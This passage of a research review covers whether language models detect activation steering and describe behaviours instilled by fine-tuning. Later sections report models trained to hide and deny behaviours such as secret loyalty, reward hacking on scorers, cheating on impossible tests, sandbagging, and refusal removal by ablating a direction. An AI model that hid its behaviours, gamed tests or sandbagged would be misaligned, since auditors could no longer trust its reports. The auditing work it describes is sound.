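However, the swap replaces the model's record of what the user asked as well as its plan. A request for haggis followed by an answer about pizza is good evidence of interference, whether or not the model has any record of planning to discuss pizza. Lindsey's injection is a narrower change, so it provides better evidence that the plan itself matters.

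### Why a steered trait might pass as the model's own

Both experiments suggest that a model treats an output as its own when its earlier internal state fits that output. This resembles Wegner and Wheatley's theory that people feel they willed an act when a matching thought came shortly before it.

A trait vector that is active throughout a conversation could easily make a model's earlier predictions match its later reply. Suppose a researcher adds a flattery vector at every token, and the user shares a poem. The vector shifts the model's predictions toward praise as it reads the poem, and the model then writes praise. If the user asks whether it meant the praise, the stored predictions match the reply because the same vector shaped both. If the researcher instead writes the praise as a prefill, or switches the vector on partway through the reply, the earlier predictions may not match, and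 the model has a better chance of recognizing the praise as not its own.

This argument applies equally to topics. A bread vector that is active from the start would also fit a reply about bread, and Claude accepted "bread" as intended under those conditions. This kind of ownership therefore can't explain why a model would notice topics but miss traits. Any such difference should appear when the model is asked whether anything unusual is happening, because bread, unlike praise, is out of place in most conversations. When asked "Did you mean to say that?", a steered model should tend to say yes in both cases.

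It is also unclear whether trait vectors work like plans. Lindsey recorded his word vectors just before the model discussed each word, so he thought the model might mistake them for an intention to say it. A trait vector averaged over whole answers may capture how a flattering answer reads without resembling an intention to flatter. Injecting a flattery vector before a flattering prefill, then asking the model whether it meant to give that answer, could test this.

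### Style, persona and authorship

Experiments with inserted text suggest that a model's style and its preferences affect its response in different ways. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between simple options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's own turn and recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether it said, when asked, that someone else had written the text.

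Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never disowned text it had written. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models disowned it much more often but were not consistently more likely to return to their usual choice. Whether the text opposed the model's preference had a large effect on the model's choice and a smaller effect on whether it disowned the text. Part of this is unsurprising, since a model with a stable preference has little reason to abandon it after reading an argument in its favor. Still, Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual choice while claiming the opposing text as its own.

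This complicates the common guess, because an unfamiliar style was a useful sign that the model had not written the text. But Wang and colleagues changed only the text, so the model could compare the unfamiliar style with its usual one. A stylistic vector also changes the model making the comparison, and may change what it takes its usual style to be.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to play 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and had each one write one-sentence summaries of news articles. He then asked the model, in each role, whether it had written the summaries. As the ordinary assistant, it gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. For every character's summaries, the model gave the highest probability when it was playing that character.

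If a trait or style vector works like a prompted character, whether a model identifies a reply as its own may depend on whether the vector is still active when it is asked. A model steered to sound like a pirate might identify its pirate reply as its own while the steering continues, but not after it stops. G. used prompts rather than steering to create the characters, so this remains a prediction.

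In another experiment on the same model, G. steered its judgment of authorship. He showed it 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people. Without steering, its average probability of answering "Me" was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the others. Then, in roughly the first third of the model's layers, he added a direction associated with its uncertainty about the next token.

| Steering | Probability of "Me" for its own texts | Probability of "Me" for human texts |
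|---|---|---|
| Strongly toward certainty | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Strongly toward uncertainty | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |

At either extreme, the model could no longer distinguish the two kinds of text. The direction had changed how likely the model was to claim text of either kind as its own, much as a general tendency to say "yes" can distort reports of injected thoughts.

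Steering only the tokens before the summary had much of the same effect, raising the probability that the model would claim human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary's own tokens never made the model claim a human summary, and steering them in either direction made it disown its own summaries. The judgment therefore depends heavily on the model's state before it reads the text. About 90% of the effect came from a component that tracks average uncertainty over the preceding context.

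A trait vector could have this effect by accident. A vector for confidence might contain some of the certainty direction and make the model claim more of what it reads as its own, while a vector for hedging might do the opposite. Researchers who ask a steered model whether it wrote a reply therefore also need to ask it about replies it did not write. G.'s evidence comes from one model and 40 short texts, and no single direction he measured predicted the unsteered model's judgments well.

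### Breaking off and returning to the question

A model may also reject steered content without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them toward an unrelated subject. They took their steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They set each feature's steering strength so that the model's first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

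In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, though it still mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models in the study restarted and improved in under 1% of replies. None of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate rose to 31.7% with an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. These figures exclude any silent recovery, because a judge model counted only explicit restarts.

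To find the features involved, the researchers paired ordinary answers with the right questions and with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to random features with similar activity didn't reduce either rate. About half of the 26 were no more active, or were less active, when the answer was off topic, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, setting the 26 to zero reduced successful corrections from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a difference of roughly three replies, with about 240 in each condition.

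The model might restart an answer because it detected the steering, or only because it read its own text and detected that it was off topic. To test this, the researchers copied the openings of steered, off-topic replies into new conversations and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

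The cause of the recovery after the restart is less clear. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 on average with no special opening and 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text. Text the model wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery, and that some other process may help the model resist the vector. Selection may account for part of the gap, because these episodes counted as recoveries only if the later attempt scored higher than the first.

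A flattering or overly cautious answer about organizing a closet is still about organizing a closet, so the model has no off-topic text to notice. Where features had labels, the researchers avoided such cases by keeping only the more concrete half and leaving out features for conversational style and behavior, such as declining a request diplomatically. They explain that models "struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal", which is close to the common guess about traits. However, they report no comparison of restart rates between abstract and concrete features.

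## Circuits that carry the signal and circuits that suppress it

The experiments so far judge what a model registers by what it writes. Researchers can also follow an injected vector through the layers to see which parts of the model turn it into a "yes" or a "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does this for Gemma-3-27B. The researchers added the vectors of 500 words, one at a time, at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4, and put Lindsey's question to the model 100 times for each word. Gemma reported an injection on 38.2% of these trials on average and never on control trials. (That record covers only trials numbered 1 to 10. Some higher numbers set off false alarms, and "Trial 30" reliably makes the model report a thought about apples.)

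Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token position separately. To find out which parts matter for detection, the researchers replaced one part's output during injection trials with its average output on untouched trials. Replacing the attention heads of any one layer made little difference. Replacing the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only part whose output clearly made the model report an injection when copied from an injection trial into an untouched one.

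### Gates that hold the answer at "no"

The raw numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret, so the researchers used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with a large set of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. At the last token before the reply, they picked the 200 features that pushed hardest toward "no" and away from "yes", which they call gate features.

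The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, normally responds to text just before an emphatic "no", such as a question on a help page whose answer is "No." In the experiment, it is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the word's vector or subtract it.

When the researchers reset the 200 gates on injection trials to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates on trials without an injection to their values from injection trials, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates had less effect on whether the model correctly named the injected concept. When a prefill forced the model to claim a detection, resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so most of the information about the concept does not pass through these gates.

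The same tests on the 200 features that pushed hardest toward "yes" had no measurable effect. This suggests that an injection works mainly by removing a push toward "no", rather than by simply pushing the model toward "yes".

### Features that turn the gates off

A gate becomes inactive for pushes in either of two opposite directions, which a single feature cannot compute. The researchers therefore looked for earlier features that activate steadily more as injection strength increases and that suppress the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and call them evidence carriers. Some are specific to one subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal phrases, and activate for many different concepts.

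Each carrier contributes very little. The researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and copying them all into untouched trials produced reports only about 10.5% of the time. But resetting the carriers while the concept vector was still present roughly doubled the top gate's activity, so together they do suppress the gate.

The "bread" vector activates features for food and some general features. These feed features in the middle layers, and together they lower the gate in layer 45. Once the gate no longer promotes "no", the model can answer "yes".

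This account is incomplete. The top gate's activity correlates with detection at only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Injecting "monuments" also lowered the gate's activity, though less than injecting words that are easier to detect, and Gemma never reported it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked why training would produce a detector for injections when models never encountered injections during training. The circuit suggests an answer, because Gemma's gates and carriers look like ordinary features for answering "no" and for recognizing subjects and tone. The model may be reusing a general mechanism that stops it from answering "no" when enough evidence builds up against that answer.

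### The same division in attention heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, studied three smaller models without using transcoders. They showed each model ten labeled tokens and injected a word vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of its answer. The models found the right token on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier tests.

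In each model, researchers found 32 attention heads in the middle layers that affect whether it reports a position ("gate heads"), and one or two in a later layer that affect which position it names ("router heads"). Setting the gate heads to the values they have without an injection made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. The researchers also gave the gate heads values from an injection at one token and the router heads values from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token on 3% to 5%.

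*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single attention head that mattered. This is compatible with the result from Zou and colleagues, because they searched for groups of heads, and because finding one altered token among ten requires a model to move information between positions. Both studies found that models deny an injection by default, and that the injection has to overcome this denial.

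### Easy and hard concepts

Of the 500 words tested, Gemma detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It detected garlic on every trial, chocolate on 99%, trees on 97% and bread on 91%, but never silk, pillows, mirrors, irony, karma or skepticism. The easiest words tend to be concrete and vivid, while the hardest include abstract ideas and bland objects. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, so concepts that are easy for one model to detect may be hard for another.

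Gemma failed in different ways. With silk injected, it gave an ordinary denial. With irony, it denied any injection and then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. With mirrors, it denied the injection but brought up the limits of self-perception. In the last two cases, the concept shaped the reply and passed as the model's own train of thought, as people commonly expect traits to do.

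The researchers subtracted the average vector of the hard words from that of the easy words to see what separates the two groups. The resulting direction promotes "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Ordinary prompts about code or physical objects lie toward the "facts" end, while those about abstract ideas, self-correction or the model's identity lie toward the other. A vector for hedging or self-doubt might therefore be hard for Gemma to detect, though this is only a guess from the geometry.

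That direction is only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave easy words the hard words' values along it, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept the easy words' own values along it and swapped everything else, detection fell almost as far, to 44.4%. They also injected the difference between two easy words' vectors and, separately, its reverse. Gemma detected both for 23.3% of the pairs, which would be impossible if detection depended only on position along one line.

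The size of the change explains little either. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that their models located well with concepts they located badly. The changes that reached the gate heads were only 4% to 22% larger for the well-located concepts. Their alignment with what the heads respond to differed more, by 13% to nearly fourfold. Giving a bread vector and a flattery vector the same length would therefore not make them equally likely to be detected.

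### What preference training adds

In Gemma's base version, which cannot tell injected trials from untouched ones, the top gate hardly responds to injection strength. The gate therefore seems to develop during post-training. To find which stage is responsible, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with a public checkpoint from each stage.

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, OLMo still had more false alarms than correct detections. It was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, its false alarms fell to nearly zero and some correct detections remained.

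The researchers then took the checkpoint from before DPO and trained it in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs of answers:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another method that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferred answer picked at random | +0.6 |
| None | −11.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
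| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The model had to learn which of two answers was better, because seeing good answers was not enough. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8, and multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, so the model did not need examples about noticing its own thoughts. The researchers do not know why contrasting answers has this effect, and it explains only part of Gemma's ability. Their best attempt to train Gemma's base version to detect interventions with DPO reached +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the released assistant.

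### Lifting the default "no"

The researchers suspected that the trained habits of refusing requests and denying having thoughts hide real detections. They computed a refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removed it from Gemma's layers. They used an injection strength of 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Removing the direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials on which Gemma both reported an injection and named the word rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

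The top gate still responded to injections in the altered model, so it is not simply part of the refusal mechanism. Removing the refusal direction helped in Gemma and four other models, but by very different amounts, with OLMo gaining only 14.6 points at its best setting. Removing a random direction of the same size did not generally help.

In a further experiment, the researchers used DPO to fine-tune the same five models on separate sets of about 1,000 answer pairs. In one set, the preferred answer claimed some functional counterpart to human inner states and the rejected answer denied it. Training on this set improved detection in all five models at a strength of 2, with false alarms near zero. Pairs that favored an emotional tone also led to more reports, but false alarms rose sharply. Pairs that favored hedging had no effect. The first result supports the idea that trained denials suppress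 detection. The second raises a problem for tests of style vectors, because an emotional tone may itself make a model claim to notice something.

In their last intervention, the researchers trained a single bias vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial, whether or not they injected a concept. Training rewarded Gemma for naming the injected word on injection trials and for denying an injection on the others. On 100 words left out of training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. One fixed vector cannot contain information about words it was never trained on, so Gemma must already have had most of what it needed to detect and name them. The vector partly biases Gemma toward answering "yes" and suppresses the top gate.

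The vector did not improve Gemma's self-knowledge in general. With it in place, Gemma recognized only 16.1% of replies that someone else had written in its turn, down from 36.3%. Gemma also became less likely to acknowledge hints that had changed its answers to test questions. Because the training examples were short, its replies became much shorter, which may have contributed. The result fits Lindsey's evidence that flagging an injection and disowning an output depend on different mechanisms, so a model that gets better at detecting injected concepts may get worse at recognizing replies that were not its own.

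### A signal that fades before the answer

*Latent Introspection* looked for cases where a model detects an injected concept but doesn't report it in its reply. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model with 64 layers. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 only during the first exchange of a conversation, then asked the model about an injected thought and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

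That probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model's replies alone would have suggested that it detected nothing. The researchers therefore used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to convert them into word probabilities. Trials with and without an injection began to differ around layer 48. The difference peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Gates like Gemma's could cause this drop, but nobody has tested this in Qwen.

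The researchers added to the prompt the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a language model's later processing can use its earlier internal states. This raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only to 0.8%. If these probabilities are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2, so the model became better at detecting injections, not just more willing to say yes. Documents about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less with this version of the question.

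The model did not need an accurate explanation to detect injections, however. The researchers also scored each prompt by averaging the model's accuracy on injected and untouched trials, so chance is 50%. With the document, accuracy was 70% when they correctly described the injection in the prompt and 84% when they wrongly claimed to have fine-tuned the model's weights, so the model evidently could not distinguish injection from fine-tuning. Without the document, it scored 68% on a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document raised the false alarm rate to 97% and lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

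Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 points for the concepts. But injections also moved the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Uncertainty may therefore account for some of the effect.

The model's success at naming concepts should also count for less, because a programming model may guess "programming" by default, much as other models guess "apple". With the document in the prompt, the internal signal pointed to "programming" on 43% of trials across all nine concepts, and almost never to "bread".

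### States that no prompt can produce

Singh and colleagues found that models confuse injections with manipulated prompts. A model could tell the two apart in principle only if no prompt could produce exactly the same internal state as an injection. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, in general, no prompt can.

A model can read only a finite number of prompts because their length is limited, while its activations can take a continuous range of values. The mapping from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that some activations don't come from any prompt. Prompts reach only scattered points in the space, and a random steering vector added at one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

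Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. To cover this case, Mishra and colleagues compare a steered prompt with any other prompt using the function

g(Θ) = |r′ − (r + v)|²

Here Θ is the model's weights, r′ is the activation that the other prompt produces, r is the activation in the steered run before the researcher adds the vector, and v is the vector. The function equals zero only if the two states match exactly. It is also real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the function is not zero. Randomly initialized weights therefore almost surely avoid a match, and the researchers argue that ordinary training preserves this property. Even if someone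 designs a vector to force a match at one token, the two runs almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem concerns exact matches and gives no minimum distance. A vector a million times weaker than usual would also produce a state that no prompt can reach, and there is no reason to expect a model to notice it. The result applies equally to bread, flattery, random noise and the silk vector that Gemma never reported. It makes detection possible in principle but does not show that any model detects anything. It also does not settle whether a warmth vector produces a state very close to one from a friendly prompt, and Mishra and colleagues leave such near matches to future work. The proof does not cover the rounding that real computers do, although a test on a heavily rounded model gave similar results.

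Their experiments steered three models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer, using vectors for refusal and an "evil" persona. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, token by token, worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers made it choose the nearest token each time, it usually rebuilt the original prompt. Although no prompt could produce the steered activations, they were still closer to those of the original prompt than to those of the alternatives the algorithm tried.

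The researchers also tried to imitate removing the refusal direction by putting up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers in the prompt. With enough examples, Llama-3.2-1B became more likely to comply with a new harmful request, but its activations moved further from those of the steered model. Steering and prompting can therefore produce similar behavior through different internal states. The researchers did not ask the models whether they noticed a difference.

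### Traits and styles in these circuits

None of these studies traced a vector for a disposition or a style through the gates. The circuit experiments in Gemma used word vectors, and so did Zou and colleagues, who leave other kinds of change to future work.

An exploratory test in *Latent Introspection* comes closest, though it measured only the model's answers. The researchers took a version of their Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and made a vector from the difference between its activations and those of the original model. Injecting this vector raised the probability of "yes" to the question about an injection by 2.0 points on average, but it raised the probability of "yes" to questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, by 16.6 points, so the researchers do not count the result as detection.

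One poetically worded prompt was an exception, with a rise of 32.9 points and almost no change on the control questions, but one success among so many prompts is weak evidence. The overall failure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not check whether the vector captured misalignment or some other effect of the fine-tuning.

Gemma's weights and transcoders are public, so researchers could inject a flattery vector and measure the top gate directly. If the gate stayed active while the replies became flattering, the trait would have changed the model's behavior without triggering this circuit. If the gate became less active, the result would be harder to interpret, because the vector might weaken the features for "no" whatever the question, so the researchers would also need to measure the gate during the usual factual control questions.

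## Models trained to report changes made to them

An injection leaves internal signs in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that often don't show up in their answers, so a little training might be enough to make the models report it. The bias vector trained on Gemma helped it report injected words, and introspection fine-tuning helped small models locate an altered sentence. Other researchers have trained models to report vectors they had never encountered, or to describe dispositions acquired through fine-tuning.

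### Teaching a model to notice an injected word

Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B, a small model that before training detected and named the injected word in only 1 of 240 trials. He injected each word's vector only at the last token of the prompt, so the steering stopped before the model wrote its answer. After training on 40 words, the model detected and named 17 of 20 new words at the lowest strength, with no false alarms in 60 control trials. At the highest strength it still detected 95% of the injections but named only 55% of the words, partly because it kept repeating phrases such as "I detect".

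*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, revised 2026) extended this to seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data covered 500 concepts at six injection strengths. Half of the 6,828 examples about injections were negative, including untouched trials, random noise as long as a concept vector, and prompts that named the wrong concept. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. Training took about four hours per model on one graphics processor.

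The researchers tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. No model raised a false alarm in its 125 clean trials, but with that many trials the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. If zero false alarms is counted as half of one, the best model's d′ is about 4.3, compared with about 1.8 for Gemma-3-27B without its refusal direction. But after the same training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters detected only 43% of the injections, and the researchers don't know why.

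### Direction and meaning

All 500 training vectors came from Lindsey's "Tell me about" recipe, with household objects as the baseline. To find out whether the models could detect other vectors, Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for concepts in about ten different ways and scaled them all to the same length. They then compared each method's detection rate with the cosine similarity between its vectors and those from the original recipe. For two vectors u and v, this is

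cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u||v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Vectors at right angles score 0. Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the size of DeepSeek-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of 0.

Some methods, such as training a simple classifier to separate the concept's activations from the baseline, produced vectors close to the original ones. The model detected most of these at a rate of at least 67%, and one from ridge regression at 64%. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the main direction of variation, produced vectors nearly at right angles to the originals, and the model detected almost none of them. Across all the methods, the detection rate and the vectors' cosine similarity to the originals had a correlation above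 0.9.

This suggests that a vector's direction matters more than its meaning, because the label on a vector did not help the model when the direction was unfamiliar. However, the PCA vectors may not have carried the concept's meaning. The researchers computed them from 17 prompts about each concept, such as requests for a definition or a short story, and the largest variation among those activations could come from the type of request. The training also taught the models to answer "no" to random noise, even though noise is an intervention too. A model may therefore deny a PCA vector because it learned to answer "no" to anything that doesn't resemble a training vector.

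A vector for a trait such as flattery is the average activation over flattering answers minus the average over blunt ones. The result means that a trained detector could miss this vector simply because it points in a very different direction from any "Tell me about" vector.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not test whether the models could detect a trait or a style. Some of their new concepts have names that suggest one, such as "virtue", "cold", "legal language" and "JSON structures", but their vectors are topical, like Lindsey's vector for "courage". Gemma 2 9B detected 93.8% of the vectors for formats and technical notations at one strength, and 86.7% of those for verbs and adjectives.

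### Why a common direction could be hard to monitor

The paper also includes a mathematical argument that has consequences for traits. Suppose that activations at some point in the model vary from prompt to prompt in a bell-shaped pattern, and that a detector knows what to expect for the current prompt. The best detector for a known vector subtracts the expected activation, gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway, and measures what is left along the vector. In the simplest case, where the variation along the vector is independent of the variation in other directions, its sensitivity is

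d′ = a/σ

The sensitivity index d′ is a/σ, where a is the length of the added vector and σ is the standard deviation of ordinary activations along it. If a is 4 and σ is 1, d′ is 4 and detection is easy. If σ is 4, a vector of the same length gives a d′ of only 1.

Detection rose steeply with strength, as this predicts, from 0% at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The experiments did not vary σ. If warmth varies more between ordinary conversations than "bread" does, even an ideal detector would detect a warmth vector less reliably than a "bread" vector of the same length. That could explain a real difference between traits and topics, and researchers could check it by measuring the variation along each vector before injecting anything.

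### Turning different vectors into one signal

The researchers compared Gemma 2 9B's activations with and without an injection, layer by layer, to see how the trained model turns hundreds of different vectors into the same answer. At layer 28 of 42, where they injected the vectors, the differences in activations pointed in many directions. Over the following layers, the differences for 18 new concepts all turned steadily toward one shared "detection direction", which makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

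The researchers predicted the final difference from the injected vector with a fixed formula, Av + b, where A is a matrix that rotates and stretches the vector and b is a constant shift. For new concepts, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual differences. Stretching the vector without rotating it gave only 0.44. For "anger", the original vector had little effect on the words "Yes" and "No", while the transformed one strongly promoted "Yes" and suppressed "No".

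Before training, the model already transformed injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but in a different direction. When the researchers gave the trained model the difference predicted by the formula for this earlier transformation, it did not report an injection. They conclude that training redirected an existing process. Disabling the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%, so no small group of heads seems to be responsible for it.

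The same formula could give an early indication of whether the model would report trait vectors. If the formula moved a flattery vector toward the detection direction, the model would probably report that vector. However, the researchers fitted the formula only to concept vectors, so it may not hold for others.

### Noticing without resisting

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found no sign that models trained to detect steering resist it. In one test, they took 150 factual questions, made a vector for a plausible wrong answer to each, and counted how often steering produced that answer. All seven trained models gave the wrong answer more often than their untrained versions did, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

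The other test used a vector made from 50 pairs of prompts in which the model complied with or refused harmful requests. This is a dispositional vector, but the researchers used it only to measure behavior and never asked the model whether it had noticed. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 100 harmful requests at these rates:

| Steering strength | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
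| None | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Much of the gap existed without steering, so the training itself had weakened the model's refusals, as even harmless fine-tuning often does. Whether the training also made the model easier to steer depends on the measure. The strongest steering raised the compliance rate by 32 percentage points after training and 18 before. However, it multiplied the odds of compliance by about 4 after training and about 23 before, though the figure of 23 depends on a single compliant reply without steering.

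These tests show that learning to report an injection doesn't automatically protect a model from its effects. They leave open whether a model could use what it detects to resist, because the training didn't reward resistance and the test prompts didn't mention steering. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off a steered answer and returned to the question, so some resistance can occur without training to report injections. The researchers suggest rewarding correct answers given under steering, but they don't know whether a model could learn both to report injections and to resist them well.

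### What else the training improves

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman asked whether a model trained to report injections also gets better at related tasks. They trained Gemma-3-27B on 300 nouns, injecting the raw vectors without amplifying them and only while the model read the prompt. Many prompts replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary words, such as "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so a general tendency to say yes would not have helped.

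One version of the model was trained only to detect injections, and another was also trained to name the injected concept. On 50 new nouns, both detected every injection and raised no false alarms. Before training, the model reported an injection on 37.2% of trials with one and 75.4% of trials without one. The version trained to name concepts named 84.6% correctly, and some of its errors were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception". The version trained only on detection named 2.6% correctly. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting a change and identifying it are separate abilities. A model trained to detect trait vectors might likewise report a change correctly but be unable to identify that it had become more flattering.

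Thompson and colleagues then asked the models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a concept, and measured how strongly the concept appeared in their activations. Neither version controlled this significantly better than the original model. They also injected a concept and asked about its properties without letting the model name it. When the concept was "concrete", all three versions said it was a living thing. The version trained to name concepts answered "champions" when asked for the opposite of the injected concept "champions". Each question was tested on only about six concepts, so a modest improvement could have been missed, but the answers look more like a habit of saying the injected word than an ability to reason about it.

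The researchers also found that versions with fewer trainable weights were more likely to wrongly answer "yes" to unrelated questions during an injection. They therefore used a larger adapter, but the result shows that a model can score perfectly on a detection test while having a general bias toward "yes".

### Describing behaviors learned in fine-tuning

None of this training involved a disposition. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did study dispositions in *Introspection Adapters*, a project led from Anthropic's fellowship program, but they instilled them by fine-tuning the model's weights. They made hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B and gave each a known behavior. One downplayed fire risks, another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another brought up tidal pools in any context.

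They then trained a single set of additional weights, the introspection adapter, across all these copies. With the adapter attached, each copy had to describe its behavior when asked general questions about its quirks or harmful tendencies. The researchers removed explicit mentions of the behavior from many of the training answers so that a copy couldn't learn the description from its training text. A further round of training with DPO favored accurate descriptions over invented ones.

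The adapter also worked on models with behaviors it was not trained on. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and their makers trained them to deny these behaviors. An AI investigator using the adapter found the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The investigator had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The adapter drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues note in a post on Anthropic's website that such counts don't measure how easily an auditor could tell the correct description from the false ones.

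Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in the system used to score its answers. It admitted 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores, which was the purpose of all 52. A model can apparently describe many of its habits without describing the disposition that connects them.

The models seem to have part of this ability before the adapter is attached. In Qwen3-14B, an adapter limited to a very simple change in one layer was 68.9% as successful as the full adapter. Adding one constant vector in one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Like the results with Gemma's bias vector, these findings suggest that much of the information was already in the models.

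One experiment tested something especially close to a flattery vector. It used a model that praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but behaved normally with other people, and a second model that cheated on impossible programming tests. Neither ever admitted its behavior when asked directly. When the researchers fine-tuned these behaviors into a model and attached an existing adapter, the model described them in 22% and 26% of its answers. When they instead trained a new adapter on models that already had the behavior, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. An adapter can therefore enable a model to report its dispositions, but this is harder when the adapter has never been trained on a version of the model without them.

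### False confessions

The adapters often make models describe behaviors they don't have. This is especially common when researchers attach an adapter to the original model, which then reports behaviors from the adapter's training set. To measure one type of false report, Shenoy and colleagues looked for claims of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of answers from two models that did sandbag and 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not. If one model in ten sandbagged, only about 19% of these claims would be true. The true claims were also wrong in their details, because the models mostly repeated a pattern from the adapter's training, in which a model fails at some subject unless it receives a password.

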